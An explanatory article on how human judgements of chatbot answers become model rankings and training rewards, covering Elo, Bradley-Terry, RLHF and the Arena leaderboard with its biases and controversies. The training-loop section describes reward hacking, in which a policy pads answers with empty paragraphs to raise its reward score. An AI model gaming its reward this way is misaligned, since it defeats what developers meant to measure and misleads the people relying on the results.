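# Turning human judgements of AI outputs into rankings and rewards: Elo-style comparison, thumbs feedback and weighted ratings

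## What kinds of human judgement are collected, and what are they used for?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on people to judge what the models write. A program can check a sum or run code, but someone usually has to read an explanation, a summary or a poem to judge it. These judgements then have to be converted into numbers, because ranking models and training them both require numbers. People mostly give their judgements in one of three forms: pairwise comparisons, in which they pick the better of two answers; thumbs feedback, a yes-or-no reaction to a single answer; and criterion ratings, scores on a short scale for qualities such as correctness.

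Some of the people who judge AI outputs are labellers, who are paid and follow written instructions. Others are users, who talk to a deployed model for their own purposes while the company running it may record their clicks and votes.

### One prompt, two answers

An AI might give two different answers to the prompt "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" Answer A explains in two sentences that air pressure falls with height, so water needs less heat before it can turn to vapour. Answer B is five paragraphs long. It opens by praising the question, explains pressure well, adds a tip about cooking pasta for longer, and says water boils at 90 °C at the summit of Everest, when it actually boils at about 70 °C.

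In a pairwise comparison, a labeller sees both answers side by side. If she looks up the Everest figure and picks A, the record holds the prompt, the two answers and the fact that A won. With thumbs feedback, a user sees only the answer the chatbot wrote, which here is B. If he likes the pasta tip and clicks thumbs-up, the record holds the prompt, answer B and "up". For criterion ratings, another labeller scores each answer from 0 to 4 on each criterion. She gives A 4 for correctness and 2 for completeness, and gives B 2 for correctness and 4 for completeness. The weighted quality score is the sum of each rating times its weight. If the developers weight correctness at 0.7 and completeness at 0.3, A scores 3.4 and B scores 2.6.

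A team that had only the thumbs feedback would push its model towards answer B, but with either of the other records it would push the model towards answer A.

### What each record leaves out

A comparison records only which answer the labeller preferred. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in the set may be incorrect. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that both comparisons and longer rankings omit how much better one answer was than another and why the labeller thought so.

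Some teams also ask labellers how much better one output is than the other. A five-point form runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". In its early work, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an eight-point form with no middle option, so that labellers had to choose. According to Lambert, Anthropic still reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training on them.

The labeller guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, ask labellers to rate the overall helpfulness of each answer, with 5 as the top mark, and to record how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. The ratings show how good each answer is, and the strength of preference should follow the difference between them. If neither answer is valid, both ratings must be 2 or lower, so anyone using the data can see that the preferred answer was still bad.

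A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so it can't show whether the user would have preferred another one. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes binary feedback as easy to collect and interpret. That seems right for a labeller answering a set question. It's more doubtful for a user's click, which may reflect a correct answer, a pleasant tone or relief at being done, and users who don't click leave no rating.

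Criterion ratings show how good an answer is and partly why, but they depend on how each labeller uses the scale, so one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4. They can also depend on whether answers are shown alone or in pairs, as an experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found. Annotators rated answers one at a time, then in a further round rated answers in pairs, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers turned both sets of ratings into an order (an answer with a 7 beats an answer with a 5), and the two orders disagreed on 58% of the 500 comparisons they checked. Some of these disagreements may be a tie in one round and a winner in the other, rather than a reversal, but 58% is still high for what looks like the same question. The researchers attribute the disagreement to people attending to different qualities when a second answer is in view.

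Some prompts have no correct answer to look up. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for the same prompt in February 2025, and asks which is better. Two careful labellers can pick different poems, and each choice will be an accurate record of that labeller's preference.

### Ranking models and training them

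Developers use these judgements to rank models and to train them. To rank models, they treat each comparison as a match between the models that wrote the answers. Arena, a public website where visitors vote for one of two answers or declare a tie, works this way. The calculation uses only the result of each match, such as model X beating model Y, and ignores what the answers said. It produces one score per model. Training requires a score for each individual output, which depends on the output's wording and need not take into account which model wrote it.

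Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used comparisons both to train a model and to evaluate it. At the AI company OpenAI, they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on labellers' rankings of individual answers. Labellers then compared the finished model with GPT-3, the model it started from, on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs 85% of the time. This figure compares two models over a whole set of prompts, so it can't be used to judge whether any particular InstructGPT answer was good.

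ChatGPT has at times shown users two replies and asked them to choose one. Lambert notes that some companies train on such choices, while others use them only to compare models.

### Scores, odds and probabilities

Much of the arithmetic is the same for both uses. A score measures how strong a model is or how good an answer is. For example, answer A might score 1.2 and answer B 0.2. In a system built on comparisons, only the difference, here 1.0, matters, because adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early study that trained simulated robots and game-playing systems on comparisons, therefore shifted its scores to an average of zero by convention.

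The sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^(-z)), turns the score difference z (output A's score minus output B's) into the probability that a labeller will pick A. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, or about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Log-odds convert a win probability back into a score difference. A probability of 0.73 corresponds to odds of 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, the original score difference. InstructGPT's win rate of 85% gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 and a score difference of about 1.7. This conversion relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. Elo ratings, used in chess, apply much the same idea on a different scale and update the scores after each contest.

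The sigmoid is an idealised model of how people choose. It implies that raters hardly ever pick the worse option when the gap between the two scores is wide. Christiano and colleagues did not think this was true of their own raters, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability of picking the better option below 95%, however large the gap.

### The training loop

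Training on such scores is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. After the words "water boils at a lower", a policy might give "temperature" a probability of 0.9. InstructGPT's policy began as a copy of GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as labellers, had them write good answers, and trained the copy to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

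The next step is to collect the judgements. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Such data has since come to be bought and sold commercially. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 as small, with data delivered in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. AI models now supply some of the judgements too, but outsiders do not know what share.

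Next the developers fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. They adjust it until its scores predict the labellers' choices. They need it because training the main model takes far more judgements than people could give. The final stage of InstructGPT's training ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

In that stage the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. Training tries to increase the reward signal, which in the simplest case is the reward model's score minus a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty. This penalty is a deduction for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the policy as it was before this stage. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2, and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the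 reference model to write it. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with a penalty weight of 0.1 the deduction is 0.3 and the reward signal is 0.9. The developers can then collect new comparisons on the updated policy's answers, fit a new reward model and repeat the process.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and it is likely to be least reliable on text unlike anything the labellers judged. Without some restraint, training tends to push the policy towards text for which the estimate is too high. This is called reward hacking, where the reward goes up without improving what the developers wanted it to measure. For example, if labellers slightly favoured fuller answers, the reward model might add 0.1 for every paragraph. A policy could then gain a full point by padding its answer with ten empty paragraphs that don't help the reader.

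Christiano and colleagues found that fresh human feedback during training helped stop their systems from exploiting such weaknesses. The problem persisted, however. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, lists reward hacking among the documented failures of RLHF and calls the procedure "fiddly". It also describes a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

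### Where the methods came from

The statistics go back to the late 1920s, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rank chess players in tournaments where they had not all met equally often. He gave each player an unknown strength, looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable, and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, knows of no earlier publication of this model for chess. (He dates Zermelo's paper to 1928; many later authors cite it as 1929.) The psychologist Louis Thurstone had published a closely related model in 1927, which used a bell curve instead of the sigmoid. Little followed until 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at Zermelo's model independently, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. It has been named after Bradley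 and Terry since.

Arpad Elo, a physics teacher at Marquette University, took up the problem in 1959 as chairman of a United States Chess Federation committee. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) describes the resulting system, which converts differences in rating into winning probabilities. He states that the scale has no fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. The American federation has used the system since 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. Glickman thinks that Elo, like the prominent researchers on paired comparison in the 1950s, may not have known of Zermelo's paper, since they did not cite it. The earliest citation of the paper he could find in the paired comparison literature is by Irving Good, in 1955.

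Comparisons entered the training of modern neural networks through work on simulated robots and Atari video games. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a hand-written reward. People had to judge less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. The paper applied learning from human preferences at a larger scale than earlier work, of which it credits 2012 studies by Akrour and by Wilson in particular. It also likened the difference in predicted reward between two clips to the difference in Elo points between two chess players. From 2019 researchers applied the approach to language models that summarise text, and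 InstructGPT extended it to the general range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted.

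## How do head-to-head votes become a ranking of models?

Arpad Elo's rating system uses one formula to predict the result of a game and another to correct the players' ratings afterwards. The best-known public ranking of chatbots began with both formulas but later replaced the second with a calculation that uses every game at once.

### Elo's two formulas

The prediction is player A's expected score:

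E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so without draws the expected score is A's chance of winning. The formula is the sigmoid again, but it uses powers of 10 instead of e and divides the rating difference by 400. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a score difference of 1 on the earlier scale equals about 174 Elo points.

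After the game, A's rating changes according to how surprising the result was:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is A's actual score, and K sets how far a single game can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

Suppose a model rated 1500 is compared with one rated 1400, with K = 32. The higher-rated model's expected score is 0.64. If it loses, its rating falls by 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, to 1479.5, and the other model's rating rises to 1420.5. A win would add only 11.5 points to the higher-rated model's rating. If it wins 64% of such comparisons, its gains and losses cancel out on average.

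Each update starts from the ratings after the previous game, so the order of the games matters. Suppose two models, A and B, both start at 1000, play each other 20 times and win ten games each. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, B finishes about 130 points ahead, which means B is predicted to win 68% of future games between them. If the order is reversed, A finishes 130 points ahead. Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, because players improve and decline. But if the language models haven't changed during the games, the 130-point gap is entirely error.

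A smaller K shrinks this error. With K = 4, the same 20 games leave a gap of only about 4 points. But a small K also makes a new model's rating slower to become accurate. If a new model is 200 points stronger than its opponents but starts with the same rating, it gains about 8 points a game at first with K = 32, and about 1 with K = 4.

### Fitting all the games at once

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i a positive strength π_i and sets the chance that i beats j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score, this chance becomes the sigmoid of the score difference, which is the same prediction Elo makes. Bradley-Terry differs from Elo in how the strengths are estimated. It uses Zermelo's method, now called maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the strengths that make the whole record of results most probable. The probability of the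 record is calculated by multiplying together the predicted chances of all the results in it.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 200 of 300, and A beats C in 75 of 100. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 fit exactly:

- A against B: 3/(3+2) = 0.60
- B against C: 2/(2+1) = 0.67
- A against C: 3/(3+1) = 0.75

Any other ratio fits the votes worse. For example, the results are about 5.5 times as probable under strengths of 3:2:1 as under 4:2:1. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of each ratio by 400 gives the gap in Elo points, so A leads B by 400 × log10(3/2), about 70 points, and B leads C by 400 × log10(2), about 120. If C is set at 1000, B scores 1120 and A scores 1191. The order of the 500 votes does not affect these scores.

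Real votes rarely fit so neatly. Suppose A had beaten C in only 52 of their 100 votes. A would still win most of its votes against both B and C, and B would still win most of its votes against C, but no set of strengths would reproduce all three results. The maximum-likelihood fit puts B about 4 points above A, even though A won 60 of their 100 votes. This is because the fit matches each model's total number of wins, and A's narrow win over C, which B beat easily, counts against A.

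Elo's update is a shortcut to this fit. The logarithm of the predicted probability of a game's result rises with A's score at the rate S_A − E_A, the term in Elo's formula. Each Elo update is therefore a small step that increases the likelihood of the latest game alone, and K sets the size of the step. The full fit maximizes the likelihood of all the games together. In a technical note on both versions, Arena says that the running score never converges and calls this both its benefit and its drawback. The score can follow a model that changes, but it keeps fluctuating around the right value for one that doesn't.

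### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in spring 2023 with a few open-source models. Visitors write their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models, and can keep chatting before they vote. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing don't count towards the ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asked for comparisons rather than marks because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, with 77% of the conversations in English.

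Arena excludes some votes from the ranking. It discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, since those votes are no longer blind. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these make up under 4% of the total. Arena also caps the votes it counts on the most repeated prompts, which removes around 10%, and drops users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

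Arena's launch team chose Elo because it could handle many models without testing every pair, place a new model after relatively few votes, and rank all the models in a single order. Arena published its first Elo table after about a week, based on 4,700 votes.

### Why Arena dropped the running update

Arena's ratings moved around more than its team liked. The US Chess Federation deals with this by lowering K as a player completes more games. Arena's team tried tuning K, then settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and computing Elo ratings for each. This steadied the scores, but the team also used the spread across the shuffles to measure uncertainty, and the resulting ranges were too wide.

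In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, the site switched from Elo to a Bradley-Terry fit. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, pointed to two differences from chess in its *Chatbot Arena* post announcing the change. Elo suits players who are scattered around the world and need their ratings revised after each event, whereas LMSYS had every vote in one place. Most models also stay the same from one game to the next, unlike chess players. The average scores hardly changed, and the rankings were almost identical. The main gain was in the uncertainty estimates, which became wider for new models with few votes, as they should.

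A company can, however, replace the model behind a product name without notice. To stay closer to the assumption that a model's strength is fixed, LMSYS split GPT-4 into its March and June 2023 versions, which it had previously ranked as one model. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that gives the older model an expected score of 57% against the newer one. This didn't prove that users preferred the older version, because the site's visitors or their prompts might have changed, and the March version had never competed against the models added after July. LMSYS put the March version back online to check, and its results held up over the first 1,000 new votes.

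### What to do with ties

Visitors can also click "tie" or "both are bad", and the Bradley-Terry model has no probability for either. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. If X beats Y in 40 of 100 votes, loses 30 and ties 30, the fit treats this as 55 wins and 45 losses, which puts X about 35 points ahead. Leaving out the ties gives X 40 wins in 70 votes and a lead of 50 points. Both numbers are valid, the smaller for predicting X's average score over all votes and the larger for predicting who wins when a voter has a preference.

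Other statistical models give ties their own probability. In the 1967 Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a tie whenever the difference between the two competitors falls below a threshold. The chance that i beats j becomes π_i / (π_i + νπ_j), where ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. With ν = 1.5, two equal models each win 40% of the time and tie 20%. If one is three times as strong as the other, it wins 67%, loses 18% and ties 15%. Ties become rarer as the gap widens, which seems sensible, but the same ν applies to every pair of models.

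In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1.37 million Arena comparisons among 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the comparisons. Statistical models with one tie parameter missed the observed tie rates by more than 10%. A separate parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs would risk fitting noise, so the researchers gave each chatbot its own set of tie parameters and combined the two chatbots' parameters to set each pair's tie threshold. This cut the error on ties by two orders of magnitude, and the error on wins and losses by a similar amount.

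The effect on the ranking was much smaller. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 statistical models, some of which also allowed for correlation between chatbots' performances. In their conference slides, the rank correlations between the resulting lists, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from about 96% to 100%. A tau of 96% means that two lists put 98% of all pairs in the same order. The top places were stable, and most changes were lower down. Allowing for correlation changed the ranks more than the treatment of ties did. The better tie model therefore helps predict how often two chatbots will tie, but it gives little reason to distrust the top of a simpler leaderboard.

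### Intervals and rank spreads

A score estimated from votes would be slightly different with another batch of votes. One way to measure this variation is the bootstrap, which draws many new datasets of the same size at random from the existing votes, allowing repeats, and refits the scores to each. The range covering the middle 95% of a model's refitted scores is its 95% confidence interval. Chiang and colleagues also used a formula, the sandwich estimator, that stays valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the votes exactly. Arena switched its public leaderboard from the bootstrap to a formula in July 2025, after checking that the two gave nearly the same intervals. The company, then called LMArena, later published the code as the Arena-Rank package, which runs over 30 times faster than the old version.

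These intervals account only for randomness in the votes, not for the possibility that the voters are unrepresentative or reward style over substance.

Arena also converts the intervals into a range of possible ranks, which it calls the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above its lower end. For example, if X scores 1500±5, Y 1497±4 and Z 1480±6, X's best rank is 1 because no interval lies wholly above its own. X's worst rank is 2 because Y's interval reaches 1501, above X's lower end of 1495, while Z's reaches only 1486. Y has the same spread, and Arena regards the two as tied even though the table lists X first.

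### Choosing which models meet

A set of 400 models has 79,800 possible pairs, and votes on some pairs are far more informative than votes on others. If one model already beats another 95% of the time, one more vote on that pair adds little information. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that picks each pair with probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink its confidence interval. The interval's width falls with the square root of the number of votes, so the benefit of an extra vote drops quickly. Other things being equal, the rule is about 1,000 times as likely to pick a pair with 100 votes as a pair with 10,000.

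Uneven sampling is also a problem, because the pairs that meet most often have the most influence on the fit. In the three-model example where A beat C in only 52 of 100 votes, B came out ahead of A largely because B's good results against C made up 300 of the 500 votes. If the three pairs count equally, A leads B by about 12.5 points. Arena corrects for this by giving less weight to each vote from a more common kind of match-up. This makes the comparison fairer to new and retired models, but it widens the intervals because the result depends more on pairs with few votes.

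The fit can also correct for other distortions. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it turns into battles between two randomly chosen models. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. If two models are equal but the left-hand answer wins 55% of the time, the fit can give the left-hand position a bonus of 0.2 in log-odds and leave the models' scores equal. Arena uses the same technique to adjust for style.

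### Four ranking methods on the same votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with two other methods, Glicko and a Markov-chain method. Glicko, which Mark Glickman introduced in 1995, extends Elo by also storing each player's rating deviation, a measure of how uncertain the rating is. A player with few games has a large deviation, so its rating moves quickly, and a result against an opponent with an uncertain rating counts for less. The Markov-chain method ranks models higher the more time imaginary walkers spend on them. When a walker looks at a match between two models, it goes to the winner with a fixed probability, 0.8 by default, and otherwise to the loser.

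The researchers used two datasets. The first held 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes on 57 models, some with fewer than 1,000 matches and others with over 30,000. The second, SLAM, held 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, each with 501 to 529 matches.

In one test, the researchers took sets of three models in which the first beat the second in most of their matches and the second likewise beat the third, then measured how often the final ranking kept that order. In another, they fitted each method to 75% of the votes, predicted the rest, and scored the predictions with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

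| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction (F1), Arena | Prediction (F1), SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced SLAM data, the choice of method barely affected prediction, and all four rankings stayed close to a plain list of win rates. The low figures for keeping the order are probably due to small samples. The eleven models form 55 pairs, each with about 52 matches, so many of the majorities could be due to chance.

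Elo predicted best on the Arena data, but Daynauth and colleagues advise against it because its results are unstable. When they tried 100 values for each method that has an adjustable setting, Elo's accuracy varied the most, and the best value of K, Elo's setting, was below the usual 32. On SLAM, some models kept changing places in the ranking even after the researchers averaged over 1,000 random orders of the matches. Elo's 0.90 therefore depends on a good choice of K, which someone building a new leaderboard would have to find by trial.

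They recommend Bradley-Terry for small or evenly matched datasets and Glicko for large, uneven ones. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) repeats the advice and warns that Bradley-Terry can make a newer model look stronger than it is when some models have played many more matches than others. The case for Glicko is weaker than this advice suggests. Glicko kept the voters' order in only 57% of the Arena triples, against 77% for Bradley-Terry. The main example of Bradley-Terry going wrong is GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, so it does not show what happens to a new model with few votes.

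Arena still uses Bradley-Terry and handles new models through weights and wider intervals. That seems reasonable for models that don't change, as long as readers look at the intervals.

### Reading the leaderboard of November 2026

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on 9,241,799 votes in its main text category. The last column below shows the leader's expected score, calculated from each rating gap using Elo's formula, with a tie counting as half a win.

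| Model | Maker | Score | Leader's expected score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1512 | 52.2% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 1512 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 | 52.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1502 | 53.6% |

The model in 15th place, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 1493, so the leader should win only about 55% of votes against it. Smaller gaps mean very little. Claude Fable 5, at 1504, was 2 points above Claude Fable 5.2, so it should win about 503 of every 1,000 votes between them. It would take roughly 100,000 direct votes to distinguish that from an even match.

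A slightly earlier Arena table, from the middle of the month, includes the intervals. The leader, which from its score must be Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1526±10 on 4,273 votes. The runner-up, also from Google, scored 1522±5 on 20,779. It had nearly five times as many votes and an interval half as wide, roughly as the square-root rule predicts. The leader's interval extended down to 1516, low enough for the second- and third-placed models to overtake it, so its rank spread was 1 to 3.

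Scores also drift in the weeks after a model joins. Arena (2026) scored Gemini 4 Neon at 1518 on November 18 and 1512 four days later. Its 7-point lead over Muse Wonder, which was at 1511 on November 18, had disappeared by the end of the week.

Large gaps are more informative. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was still in the mid-November table with a rating of 1288, which was 238 points below the leader and gives the leader an expected score of about 80% against it. In Arena's version of the table without ties, the leader was at 1550 and the old GPT-4 at 1202, which raises the expected score to 88%. Ties made up 23% of the votes on the leader and 31% of those on the old model.

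The same version of GPT-4 had scored 1201 in December 2023. The model was no better in 2026, but the set of rivals and the fitting method had changed, and the scale has no fixed points. Readers therefore can't compare scores from leaderboards published at different times, and can only convert gaps between scores into win probabilities within a single table.

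## How reliable are rankings built from public votes?

Most criticism of Arena's leaderboard concerns what voters reward and how companies choose the models they enter, neither of which its confidence intervals account for.

### Longer answers win more votes

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Arena's team tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. The team suspected that voters were rewarding length and formatting, so it added four style terms to the Bradley-Terry fit:

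P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

β_A and β_B are the two models' scores. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, lists, headers or bold text. Each γ measures how strongly that feature sways voters, and the fit estimates the γs together with the models' scores.

LMSYS calculated the length difference as (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), then rescaled it so that the four γs would be comparable. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

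Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one rescaled unit longer should win 56% of the time. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of their votes, and X's answers are always one unit longer. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41. Length accounts for 0.25 of that, which leaves 0.16, so X would win only 54% of the votes if the answers were equally long.

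When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of voters' apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for longer answers.

Style control changed some ranks a great deal. The table gives ranks before and after, overall and on a set of harder prompts. Models can share a rank because Arena ranked each model by counting only the rivals that were clearly better.

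| Model | Overall | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

These corrections are estimated from observed votes, not from an experiment that varied only length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and often better, so the fit may attribute to length some votes that the model earned by being right. The fit also can't correct for unmeasured features. Arena later added a control for the sentiment of answers, and similarly warned that a positive tone and good answers may go together.

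None of these terms measures whether an answer is true. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with free public votes. Some disagreement is also normal, since many pairs of answers are close and individual users rank models differently. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often voters are wrong, but the examples do show voters choosing polished, incorrect answers over correct ones.

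### Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick second on the leaderboard. The same sentence attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

Arena responded on April 8 that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji.

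Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd as of April 12. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that this version placed behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 30-place fall exaggerates the difference, because many of the models in between had almost the same score.

Style control explained only part of the gap between the two versions, lowering the experimental one from second to fifth. The rest must have come from things the style terms didn't measure, such as tone, or from answers that voters had good reason to prefer.

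Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and attributed reports of uneven quality to companies still setting up the new models. Setup problems may explain some poor results elsewhere, but not why Meta advertised the score of a version it hadn't released.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Meta had tested many versions before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected Arena battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. They found another 16 Meta variants on Arena's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so the counts are approximate. Several of the researchers disclose that they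 work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Private testing lets a company see several scores and publish only the highest, which inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Suppose a company enters ten copies of a model whose true score is 1400, and the random error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 10 points (a 95% interval of about ±20). The highest of the ten scores will average about 1415. With 27 copies, the highest will average about 1420.

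Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company free to choose between the scores would have published the higher one, 1069, and gained the extra points by chance.

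It is less clear how many points a company can gain this way. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200 and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depends on the spread of the simulated scores, and that the researchers had chosen that spread arbitrarily. The two figures support this objection, since they imply very different spreads. Arena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

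Arena also pointed out that this gain fades as new votes arrive. If the best of ten copies scores 1415 on its first 2,000 votes, it will on average score 1400 on the next 2,000. Its combined score will then be about 1407, and with enough further votes the error disappears.

When variants really differ, the gain from choosing between them does not fade. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the chosen variant will be the one that best suits Arena's voters, who may want different things from other users. For example, the experimental version of Maverick may well have deserved second place for how much Arena's visitors liked it, but its rank was a poor guide to the model that people could download.

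### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Arena also shows some companies' models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This differs from the sampling rule that Arena's researchers had proposed, which favours the pairs of models with the most uncertain results.

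More battles also bring a company more data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the model receives, but a company whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to request a sample. An earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also allowed companies testing unreleased models to receive up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

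Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of the disagreement is over definitions, since the lower figure counts only fully open-source models. In the published paper, those models have a share of 8.9%, and including open-weight models raises it to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

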